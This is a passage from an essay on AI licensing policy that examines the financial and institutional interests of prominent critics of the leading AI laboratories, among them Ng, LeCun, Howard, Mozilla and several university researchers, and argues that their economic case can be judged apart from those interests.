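The best-known critics of the incumbents have business interests of their own. Andrew Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies, which benefit from cheap models. In April 2024 he also joined the board of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, so his attacks on the leading laboratories in 2026 didn't serve all of his interests. LeCun worked for Meta when he made his accusations in 2023. He left at the end of 2025 to found a start-up that is trying a different approach to AI, which gives him a new reason to think the fuss about existing models is misplaced. Jeremy Howard co-founded an AI company, Answer.AI, a few months after he wrote his essay against licensing.

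Mozilla has long received most of its income from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in the Firefox browser. By campaigning for open models, Mozilla has therefore often opposed Google's interests.

Some university researchers made much of the same case with less to gain, since they weren't selling chips or giving away a model to weaken a competitor. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argued against licensing in 2023, work at Princeton. Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that licensing "concentrates existing monopolies" because only some companies would be able to cope with it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who helped write the Biden White House's proposals for protecting people from harmful automated systems, thought limits on who could work on risky AI would favour the leading companies.

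They aren't entirely disinterested. Raji has held a Mozilla fellowship, and researchers who study bias or surveillance compete with those who study extinction for grants and legislators' attention. Venkatasubramanian described this competition in Congress, which he thought would deal with AI once and then move on. But these interests are small next to those of Nvidia or Meta, and they have no bearing on whether licensing would shut out small companies. Readers who distrust Ng and LeCun because of their employers and investments can find the economic part of their argument in Kapoor and Narayanan's work. Bengio 's work likewise contains most of Amodei's warning, for readers who distrust Amodei.
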